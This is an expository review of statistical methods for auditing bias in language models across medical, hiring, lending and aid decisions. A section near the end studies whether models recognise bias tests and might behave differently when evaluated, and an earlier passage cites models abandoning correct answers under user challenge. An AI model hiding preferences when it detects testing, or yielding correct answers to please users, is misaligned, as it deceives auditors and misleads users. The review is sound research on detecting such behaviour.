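Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a tester can change a patient's sex only by changing words, and can do so in many ways. The tester could replace "he" with "she", write "female", or change "28M" to "28F". Each edit combines the change of sex with its own change of wording. Epidemiologists call the assumption that all such versions have the same effect "treatment variation irrelevance". If the assumption is false, "the effect of sex" has no single value. The objection that groups cannot be flipped is about what race and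 sex are, but this problem arises whenever a tester changes a variable by rewording, including a patient's blood pressure.

Yang and colleagues propose a rewording baseline, which is the amount of output change produced by edits that keep the meaning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make the targeted edit, such as a change of sex, and count what share of the tokens it changes. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.
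2. Have a language model paraphrase the original text, keeping the meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run the tested model on the original, the edited version and the paraphrase.
4. Test whether the targeted edit moves the output more than the paraphrase does.

In one case, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Changing her sex alters one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase used for comparison also changes one token, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache."

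The edit being tested and the paraphrase it is compared with need to be similar in size, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, whether patients could look after themselves at home. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% flipped 14%. If a one-word change of sex were compared with a paraphrase of the whole message, it would look harmless even if it had a real effect.

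They first applied the method to 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's sex should not affect the diagnosis. In an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, changing the patient's sex flipped 14.9% of the answers and paraphrasing flipped 14.1%. That is about 137 flips against 130, a difference of 7 questions. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

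√(0.149 × 0.851 / 919 + 0.141 × 0.859 / 919) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points, twice the observed gap of 0.8. Both edits start from the same questions, so the samples are not really independent. Yang and colleagues used a test that allows for this and got a p-value of 0.27, which means that a gap this large would be unsurprising if the two edits had the same effect. But the rough standard error gives a 95% interval from about −2.4 to +4.0 points, so sex could still account for a few percent of the answers.

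In a 70-billion-parameter model, also derived from DeepSeek-R1, changing the sex flipped 7.4% of the answers and paraphrasing flipped 6.0%. This gap of about 13 questions was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Either edit changed the larger model's answers only about half as often as the smaller model's, which makes a small effect easier to detect. A model may therefore pass a fairness test only because its instability hides the bias.

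### Re-analysing MedPerturb

MedPerturb is a set of patient messages in which Gourabathina and colleagues changed the patient's sex and the writing style. They reported that these changes influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 cases, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases, and adding dramatic or "colorful" language. For each case, the models answered yes or no to whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, and receive resources such as laboratory tests. Yang and colleagues measured change in five ways, which made 120 tests in total. About six of these would be significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold, so they used a stricter threshold of about 0.4%. Only five tests passed, all for colorful language with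 the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect.

The style results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. Compared with a paraphrase, colorful language flipped an extra 17% of the smaller model's answers about managing at home and an extra 2% of the larger model's. When the baseline instead added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment," the figures were 26% and 10%. Yang and colleagues prefer the paraphrase because adding a sentence changes far fewer tokens than colorful rewriting does. Gender edits had no significant effect on this measure against either baseline.

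They also compared each edit with ten runs of the unchanged prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeated runs did. Swapping gender did so on two of the three questions in the larger model. But 12 of the 14, including both gender results, were indistinguishable from paraphrasing. Part of this difference may arise because the two comparisons used different measures and the paraphrase test is more demanding. Even so, an auditor who controls only for random variation between runs is likely to attribute too many changes to the patient's group.

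### Checking that the method can find an effect

A test that cannot detect an effect would also produce mostly null results. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far more than with a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was borderline. On the larger model, the age change had little effect.

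The positive control shows only that the method detects a very large effect. Yang and colleagues ran a better test of its power on short professional biographies, where they expected bias because models learn from text that associates men with higher-status jobs. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words and asked again.

Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. For a biography with a 50% chance of being labeled "professor", this would reduce the chance to 38%. Most biographies were far from even, because the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies. As a result, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did in the larger model, or about 31 of 4,472. In a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller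 model's flip rate was not significantly above the baseline, although the shift in log-odds was still clear.

### What each measure records

Flip rates missed most of this effect because they count only decisions that cross a threshold. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the change in the model's probabilities. One such measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after an edit, and *M* is their average, then

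JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*).

The result is 0 when nothing changes and 1 when the two versions have no possible answer in common. It is never negative, so it gives the size of a change but not its direction. A signed measure, such as the change in log-odds, gives both.

| Chance of "yes" before and after the edit | Does the most likely answer flip? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Change in log-odds |
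|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 85% to 95% | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 55% to 45% | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the divergence detected moderate effects almost every time in conditions where the flip rate hardly ever did. The flip rate is especially likely to miss effects when nearly every answer is the same. The smaller Llama model, for instance, recommended tests or other resources for 99 of 100 patients, so small shifts in its probabilities had almost no chance of flipping an answer.

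To find the direction, Yang and colleagues used a signed regression. They coded a swap from male to female as +1 and a swap from female to male as −1, and estimated β in

change in log-odds = β × direction of swap + random error.

Using swaps in both directions cancels any effect that they share. Suppose a swap to female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 0.7, and a swap to male raises them by 0.3. With equal numbers of each, β is −0.5. The remaining −0.2 is common to both kinds of swap, so it comes from the editing and not from the direction of the change.

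An average shift can also look large or small depending on what the tester divides it by. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models posing as survey respondents, changed one detail of each invented person, such as gender or education. One common effect size divides the average shift by the spread of the individual shifts. With 100 respondents, random variation alone gave a value of about 0.09. If a model shifted every respondent's answer by the same tiny amount, the effect size would be very large, because the shifts would have almost no spread. Dividing by the spread of real people's answers avoids this problem and shows whether the shift is large enough to matter.

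Even the direction of a change may not show whether it is good or bad. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how eleven frontier models responded when a user challenged their answers. Some models corrected mistakes and others abandoned correct answers, but a flip rate counts both the same way. Flips were also several times more common on questions where a model was nearly undecided, which are comparable to the loan applicants near the approval mark.

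### Gross change and net change

Suppose a tester changes the name in 1,000 applications, and 90 applicants move to a worse decision while 60 move to a better one. The flip rate, or gross change, is 15%. The net change is 30 applicants, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether an imbalance like this could be due to chance. If *b* decisions get worse and *c* get better, the statistic is

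(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 6.

If flips in either direction were equally likely, a value of 6 or more would occur about once in 70 audits. Suppose a paraphrase of the same applications also flips 150 decisions, but in nearly equal numbers in each direction.

| Edit | Worse decision | Better decision | Flip rate | Net shift | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
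| Name | 90 | 60 | 15% | 3 points worse | 6.0 |
| Paraphrase | 77 | 73 | 15% | 0.4 points worse | 0.1 |

An auditor who compares only flip rates can miss an effect that goes beyond rewording. In *EQUITRIAGE*, the triage audit, DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate was only slightly higher when both gender and name changed than when only the name changed. But the roughly 1,120 flips in the first test leaned against women strongly enough to give a McNemar statistic of about 150, while those in the second were almost evenly balanced.

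The same distinction weakens a striking result in *Compared to What?*. Yang and colleagues took the decision scenarios in which Tamkin and colleagues had found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people, and re-ran them on the two Llama models. They compared 14 profiles with a 60-year-old white man. On the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average. Yet none of the 14 profiles produced significantly more change than a paraphrase did.

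None of the five measures in that re-analysis reflects whether the change favours the person. In a hypothetical set of 70 scenarios, the chance of a "yes" starts at 50%. Changing the race raises the log-odds by 1 every time, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The divergences are identical, even though only the change of race consistently favours one group. Yang and colleagues report the average signed shift for each profile but not for the paraphrases, so their result shows only that the answers did not move unusually far, and doesn't rule out a consistent preference.

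A consistent direction doesn't prove that the group is the cause either, because it may come from a single name, as with Greg Baker in the pain-treatment audit. Yang and colleagues mention a more general remedy of writing the same change in several ways and checking that the effect remains.

### Matching the noise measure to the comparison

Even a careful auditor can get the noise level wrong. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe doing so in an earlier draft. They gave a model the same profile under names suggesting six groups and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This gap was about 2.4 times the typical difference between two identical runs, which they took as evidence of substantial bias.

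However, the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. For normally distributed noise, the average gap is 2.53 standard deviations between the highest and lowest of six draws and 1.13 between two draws, so a completely unbiased model would show a ratio of about 2.25. The correct comparison is with the spread among six identical runs.

After the correction, Morla and colleagues tested four models on hiring, lending and triage. Some score gaps between groups were wide, but the groups did not rank in a consistent order. In four of the hiring tests, the order was consistent, and names suggesting white men scored lowest. This effect was 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was too small to widen the overall gap.

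Measuring the noise under only one name can hide a real effect. Suppose a model approves an applicant with probability *p* under the first name and *p* + *δ* under the second. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the flip rate between the names then equals the noise under the first name plus *δ*(1 − 2*p*), a term that can be negative. If the chances of approval are 80% and 90%, two runs under the first name disagree 32% of the time, while one run under each name disagrees only 26% of the time. Changing the name seems to make the model more consistent, even though it raises the applicant's chance of approval by ten percentage points.

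Testers can also reduce the noise by fixing the seed, the number that determines a model's random draws, so that both versions of a case get the same draws. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* recommends this, but the service its researchers used to run Claude Haiku 4.5 did not accept a seed.

A rewording test must also use the same applications with every name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes a scheduling error that broke this rule. The length of the schedule for assigning names and the number of job applications had a common factor, so some applications only ever received certain names. Similarly, if a tester repeatedly went through a list of 40 applications alternating two names, the odd-numbered applications would always get the first name. In the paper's test, one group got stronger applications under two versions of the instructions,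 which looked like an effect of the wording.

### Limits of the rewording baseline

A paraphrase may change a message's meaning. For the woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes, the colorful edit was so long that the matching paraphrase also had to be an extensive rewrite. The original message ends by asking whether she should be worried, and the paraphrase adds "or consider this urgent". That phrase could reasonably affect a decision about urgency, but the method would count the effect as a reaction to harmless rewording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes inflate the baseline and make real effects harder to detect. The problem is probably smaller for gender swaps, where most paraphrases changed only a few words.

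Small samples also hide effects. The pain-treatment audit uses a standard formula for the smallest average difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, 2.80 × *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of independent pairs. If 15% of decisions flip, *s* is about 0.39, and the smallest detectable net shift is about 11 percentage points with 100 cases, as in the MedPerturb re-analysis, or 3.4 points with 1,000 cases. Measures based on the model's probabilities can detect smaller effects, but the developers of some commercial models, including Claude, do not provide those probabilities. These measures are also of little use for open-ended answers.

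A null result therefore means the test could not distinguish the effect of the group from the effect of rewording. To argue that any bias is negligible, an auditor must show that the gap is reliably below a stated size, as the pain-treatment audit did for pain ratings.

Even with a null result, about 137 of the 919 exam answers still changed when the patient's sex was swapped. The comparison with paraphrasing only casts doubt on whether sex was the reason.

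### Instability as a harm in itself

Nemotron-3-Super, the least stable model in the triage audit, leaned only slightly against men, so it is close to fair when judged by net change. But when a question has only one right answer, every flip means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Paraphrasing the exam questions caused about 130 flips, so at least that many of the 1,838 answers (about 7%) were wrong.

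Balanced flips can also do more harm than good. If 75 patients move to a less urgent level and 75 to a more urgent one, the net shift is zero. But a patient who waits in the queue with a heart attack may lose far more than a patient with a minor injury gains by seeing a doctor early.

An unbiased lottery can satisfy the individual-fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues, which allows random decisions provided that similar people have similar chances. A model meets this condition if it gives every patient with the same symptoms a 60% chance of urgent care, but not if it gives 90% under one wording and 30% under another, assuming that the wording is irrelevant to the patient's need. Even a uniform 60% chance is hard to defend in triage. Lotteries make sense when people have equal claims to something scarce, whereas a triage level is supposed to reflect how ill the patient is.

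A model's decisions may also be less stable for some groups than for others without favouring any group on average. *EQUITRIAGE* found similar flip rates across racial groups for Nemotron, from 42.8% to 45.3%, but for DeepSeek the rate was 11.5% for White patients and 14.5% for Hispanic patients. An auditor who checked only whether flips in each direction balanced out would miss such a difference in reliability.

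A hospital could make decisions steadier by running each case in at least three wordings and taking the middle urgency level, since two conflicting answers have no middle. This would reduce the influence of any one phrase, but if the model rates women as less urgent in most wordings, the middle level will also be lower for women.

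## How the signal, the question format and recognition of the test change the result

Besides the wording, a tester has to choose how to signal a person's group, what to ask about that person and how obvious to make the comparison. Most audits fix all three choices in advance and report one result. In 2026, several research teams tested the same models while varying these choices. Their results explain some of the disagreement between earlier audits, but less than some of the researchers suggest.

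### Four ways to signal race

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether some treatment they had received was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender, and the models had to reply with "yes", "no" or a dollar figure. The prompts signalled race with one of four cues:

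- a stored note giving the user's first name, such as Tyrone, from one of three lists of names
- a translation of the question into African American English, so that "I have had" became "I done had"
- an earlier chat between a language model and a real person from the group, placed before the question
- a stored note stating the user's race, gender or both

For the dialect cue, the White version was simply the original question in standard English.

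For every question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far each cue moved the average answer from the answer without any cue. This gave each cue a list of shifts, one per question, and they measured the correlation between pairs of lists. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. The correlation averaged about 0.98 between the Black and White versions of the same cue, but only about 0.66 between different cues for the same group.

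These figures describe the pattern of the shifts, not the size of the gap between groups. An invented example shows the difference. Its numbers are the changes, in percentage points, in how often a model says "yes, see a doctor" in response to three medical questions.

| Question | Black name | White name | Note saying the user is Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +6 | +8 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
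| 3 | +8 | +12 | +2 |
| Average | +2 | +6 | +2 |

The lists for Black and White names have a correlation of 1, yet the model sends White users to the doctor 4 points more often on every question. The Black name and the note have the same average effect, but their correlation is only 0.5 because they affect different questions. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore compatible with bias, because it means that adding a name changes the answers to much the same questions, whichever name is used.

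Cues of the same type agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.99 between lists that had almost no names in common. Names and explicit notes had a correlation of 0.84, while dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with the other cues. Some of this contrast may come from the design. Each question had 100 names per race from each list but only one dialect version. An average over fewer answers contains more random variation, which lowers its correlation with other results. The researchers also compared every cue with the same few answers to the plain question, so an unusual answer to it would shift the results for all the lists together.

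### Why the direction can reverse

Comparing the groups directly gives stronger evidence. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.959 with one cue to 1.024 with another, so the model said "yes" less often to Black users with the first cue and more often with the second. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one pair of cues gave clearly opposite results.

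Reversals are easy to produce because the racial gaps are small compared with the effect of the cue. In a repeated sample, GPT-5.2's average salary recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 depending on which cue, if any, the prompt contained. The largest racial gap under any one cue was 1.8%, or roughly $1,600.

A cue also changes more than the user's apparent race. The earlier chats made the prompts several times longer and raised their reading level by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it by less than one. Suppose a model recommends $1,000 more to users it takes to be Black and $1,500 less to anyone who writes informally. A test with an explicit note would correctly show a $1,000 advantage for Black users, while a dialect test might correctly show a $500 disadvantage because it also includes the effect of informal writing.

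Cues also differ in how clearly they signal race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts with an explicit note, 8.6% to 35.6% with names (depending on the list), 9.7% with dialect and less than 1% with earlier chats. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. It apparently responded to the language rather than to an inference about race, although the effect on people who write that way would be the same.

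Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, because three of the cue conditions were lists of names that behaved almost identically, which gave names extra weight in the vote. It makes more sense to choose cues that will appear in the real system's input. A résumé screener's input includes names, while a chatbot's also includes dialect and past conversations. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting the results separately instead of averaging them.

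Writing the same name in another alphabet can change a model's answer. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both now superseded, to predict people's scores in a mathematics competition from their names alone. With a Thai prompt and names in Thai script, GPT-4o-mini ranked people with Chinese names sixth among nine ethnic groups. When the researchers wrote the names in the Latin alphabet, it ranked them first. DeepSeek-V3's rankings hardly changed.

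Explicit labels may also encourage more stereotyping than names do. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models describe themselves as members of various groups. The descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" than when it used a label such as "a Hispanic woman". The experiment tested how models portray people, not how they make decisions about them.

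### Names as signals of class

A name that signals race usually also signals social class. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their benchmark, many of which came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also rated Black names as lower-status in 56% of ratings and never rated White names that way. They assumed 95% of Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad. Language models varied more, with one rating 93% of Black names as lower-status and another rating none that way.

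If a model gives a worse score to Lakisha Washington than to Emily Walsh, the reason may be race, class or both. Morla and colleagues accept that their benchmark measures the response to everything a name conveys. The distinction may hardly matter to someone who loses a job offer, but it helps predict whom else the model will treat badly, since a model that penalises class would also penalise White applicants with working-class names.

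To separate the two, a tester has to vary class independently. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) does this for gender in Chile by using first names and surnames typical of high and low status for both women and men. Some researchers match names on other traits instead. For the aid experiment described next, Martin Lukk chose names that people had rated as about equally competent and hardworking, but these names may still suggest different classes.

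What a model associates with a name also doesn't establish how it will decide. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a surname to an elite university. Showing that the model also makes biased decisions takes a separate test.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Audits also differ in what they ask the model to do. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, using 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content, and changed only the names to signal race and gender. Each model rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people.

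When the models rated requests singly, they slightly favoured minority claimants. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the models ranked requests, this advantage clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 positions behind White ones, equivalent to dropping one place in about every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, but the 95% interval just included zero, and Black claimants showed no clear effect.

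Lukk argues that such differences in format can explain why earlier audits disagreed. An older study by Nghiem and colleagues supports this. It found that GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3 model preferred women when choosing among job candidates but recommended lower salaries for women when considering candidates one at a time. But many of the conflicting hiring audits used the same basic format. In Lukk's list, the two studies that found an advantage for women and minorities and the four that found a penalty all presented one candidate at a time, so ranking can't explain why they disagreed.

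*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal after rebuilding ten existing bias tests and running them on the same ten models. When a model had to choose between two equal candidates, it tended to pick the woman. When it described someone in a given occupation, or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, it tended to follow gender stereotypes. A similar split appeared for class. The models chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but their descriptions still leaned towards the stereotype.

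The tests also did not consistently rank the same models as most biased. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.07, and random rankings would have averaged 0.12. The tests had only 12 to 40 questions each, so Guey and colleagues could have missed weak agreement. A buyer still can't assume that the model with the best score on one bias test would do best on another.

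Some models refused to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every question in the gender version of the hiring test because names were the only information it had. That is arguably the right response, but it leaves the tester without a score. Counting refusals as neutral would treat them as if the test had measured no bias. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting the share of refusals separately.

### Disguising the comparison

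If a prompt contains four identical requests under four names, its purpose is fairly obvious. Lukk calls this a transparent test, and compares it with disguised tests in which each person also has a different story. A disguised test must still prevent the stories from distorting the comparison. Lukk does this with a pattern called a Graeco-Latin square:

| Prompt | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
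|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Across the four prompts, every group appears once with each story and once in each place. If story 2 is especially moving, or the model tends to choose whoever comes first, all four groups benefit equally. The groups' averages over all four prompts are therefore comparable, even though no single prompt contains a matched pair.

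In the transparent tests, the typical model divided the $10,000 equally every time race or gender was the only difference. In the disguised tests, the typical model did so in only 2% of prompts about race and 28% of those about gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate the differences a model would produce in ordinary use.

Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may be due to chance. Each figure averages the size of every model's gap and ignores its direction, so random differences add to the average instead of cancelling out. An equal split has no random differences, but using different stories introduces many. Suppose a fair model's payments vary with a standard deviation of $800 for reasons unrelated to race, and each group receives 120 of them. The gap between the groups would then average about $80 by chance. Without an estimate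 of the chance gap in the disguised tests, it's unclear how much of the $121 reflects race. The figure also doesn't show which group received less.

The reason for the need mattered far more than the claimant's race. Compared with people whose hardship came from an ordinary choice of their own, people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more, and people who blamed something stigmatised, such as drinking, received $691 less. People in the stigmatised group received $795 more if they said they were taking steps to change. These differences match survey findings about who people think deserves help. Lukk's benchmark scores each model on how closely it follows those patterns, but Lukk does not claim that models should follow them.

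### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran ran a similar experiment on job applications, loan files and emergency patients to find out whether the reversal extends beyond charity. They took 12 profiles in each field from Morla and colleagues' benchmark and combined every profile with the 40 names Lukk had used. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated single profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four.

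Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian people against White people, and women against men, in each of three formats within each of three fields. None of the differences remained significant after correction. Before collecting any data, they set their main prediction, which was that Black job applicants would do better than White ones in ratings but not in rankings. They found no sign of this.

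The models still rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the difference Lukk had found. The advantage in lending was almost the same size. Both intervals exclude zero, but with 36 comparisons a few such results can occur by chance. A small advantage for Black applicants in ratings remains plausible. When Vohra and Ravikiran retested two models with reasoning switched on, the advantage in hiring almost disappeared.

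### What the null results support

Vohra and Ravikiran used three methods to work out how large a bias their study could have missed.

Vohra and Ravikiran first planted disparities of a known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The estimate was 0.48 for a planted gap of 0.50 and 0.19 for a gap of 0.25. For gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The analysis can therefore detect large gaps, but it can't reliably detect gaps of the size in dispute, such as Lukk's 0.067. Planting gaps in the rankings also tests only the statistics, not whether the models connected the names with race, which they did not measure.

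They also calculated each test's detection floor, the smallest gap it would probably detect, with the same formula as the pain-treatment audit (2.8 times the standard error). For hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 positions, so the floor was about 0.25, nearly four times the gap of 0.067 that Lukk had reported. A null result from this test alone is almost no evidence against a gap that small. They therefore collected 600 more groups of four applicants, which lowered the floor to 0.074.

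The third method, an equivalence test, checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin. The test succeeds if the whole 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published gaps as margins, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. With the extra data, the estimated gap in the hiring rankings was 0.008 positions and the interval ran from about −0.036 to 0.052, so the test succeeded.

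| Test | Detection floor | Published gap | Do the data rule out a gap that large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.064 points | 0.090 | Yes, narrowly |
| Lending, rating | 0.042 points | 0.090 | Yes |
| Triage, rating | 0.026 points | 0.090 | Yes |
| Hiring, ranking, first round | 0.251 positions | 0.067 | No |
| Hiring, ranking, with extra data | 0.074 positions | 0.067 | Yes |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 positions | 0.067 | No |
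| Triage, ranking | 0.232 positions | 0.067 | No |

The test of hiring rankings shows that any gap between Black and White job applicants is probably small, but it doesn't directly rule out a penalty for Asian applicants. The estimate of 0.008 compares Black and White applicants, while the margin of 0.067 came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

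Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. Both gaps went in the direction Lukk reported, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something about the aid requests produces the reversal. Their ranking task also allowed ties, which might matter. Lukk's instructions left no valid way to give two people the same rank, and some models broke the required format to do so.

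### The effect of list position

In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, an effect of 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender in any field was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects was too uncertain to show that being listed first matters more, so it appears to matter about as much.

A candidate's position in the list can create a false racial gap unless the test design balances it. Lukk's names for Black claimants all have the surname Washington or Jefferson. If a tester listed the candidates alphabetically, the Washingtons would usually come near the end, and the model's preference for the top of the list would look like a racial preference. A company that sorts applicants by surname could put them at a real disadvantage in the same way, even though the model had not responded to race. *Swap,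 Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a protocol for audits of automated decisions, deals with the related problem of answer order by swapping the options.

### Models that recognise a bias test

Models might treat people equally in an audit because they recognise it as an audit. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had received earlier, and asked what the request had been for. They asked both as an open question and with a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test. Two kinds of control prompt had no racial contrast. In one, the applications differed only in the applicant's hobby or neighbourhood. In the other, the applications were different but all the names came from the same group.

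| What the model had to rank | Called a bias test, choosing from a list | Called a bias test, in its own words | All four ranked equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, different races | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different applications, same race | 74% | 5% | 0% |

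The models evidently associate identical applications with bias tests, whether or not race is involved. Offering a list of options also makes the models seem to recognize tests more often than they do. They chose "fairness test" for about three quarters of the prompts that contained different applications from a single group, but rarely gave that description when asked an open question, so the disguise worked by that measure. Even so, a model that identifies a test when asked later may not have considered whether it was being tested while ranking the applicants.

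The instructions allowed ties and the applications were the same, so a tie was the correct answer. An unbiased model would give it, but so could a model that favours one group whenever applicants really differ. These results therefore do not show that models hide a preference in transparent tests, and the ties are equally poor evidence that the models have none.

Lukk suspected that equal treatment was a special response to race and gender, because models almost never split the money equally when only the reason for the need differed. But the reason for someone's need is relevant to who should get help. Vohra and Ravikiran tested hobbies, which usually aren't relevant to who should get a job, and found that models also tie applicants who differ in an irrelevant detail that has nothing to do with race. Lukk offers two other explanations for the equal splits. The prompts may resemble bias tests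 in the models' training data, which could trigger a learned response without any awareness of being tested, or the models may be applying the principle that equal cases deserve equal treatment.

The disguised tests are better evidence about hidden preferences, because the models seldom described them as bias tests and had to rank different applicants. In hiring, these tests found almost no gap between Black and White applicants. This is evidence against a large hidden preference in those five models, at least one that names can trigger. It is weak evidence about preferences triggered by dialect, or about lending and triage, where the ranking tests were too imprecise.

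Disguising a test changes the applications as well as the chance that the model recognises the test, so comparing transparent and disguised results can't isolate the effect of recognition. A more direct experiment would use the same disguised applications twice, once with a sentence saying that the request is part of a fairness audit and once with a neutral sentence of similar length. A racial gap that appeared only with the neutral sentence would be good evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

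## Searching, proving and testing inside the model

In the audits described so far, someone wrote or selected the test cases in advance. A model that passes may still be biased in cases nobody thought of. Software can search for such cases, and for some kinds of model it can prove that none exist. An auditor with access to a model's internal calculations can also change how the model represents a person's race or sex without changing the text.

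### What a set of matched pairs leaves out

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show how little a tester covers by changing one input at a time. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and the tester starts from the middle of each range. With two inputs, the possible combinations fill a square, and with three they fill a cube. One-at-a-time changes never take the tester further than 0.5 from the centre, so every test falls inside the largest circle or ball that fits. For *d* inputs, the ball's share of the space is

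π<sup>*d*/2</sup> / (2<sup>*d*</sup> × Γ(*d*/2 + 1)),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 78.5% for two inputs, 52.4% for three and 0.25% for ten. Saltelli compares leaving out the other 99.75% to total blindness about what the model does when its inputs move freely. Even 0.25% is generous, because the tests lie on ten lines through the centre and not throughout the ball.

The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, are all outside the ball. A tester would find cases there like the loan applicant whom the lender refuses only if she both moves into district A and misses a payment. Saltelli's remedy is to spread the tests as evenly as possible over all combinations. The argument is weaker against an audit that starts from hundreds of different real files, since these don't share a centre.

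Random tests avoid the geometric problem but can still miss rare flips. If the true flip rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a flip, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.1%. A lender with a million applications a year could still make about 1,000 decisions that depend on the applicant's sex.

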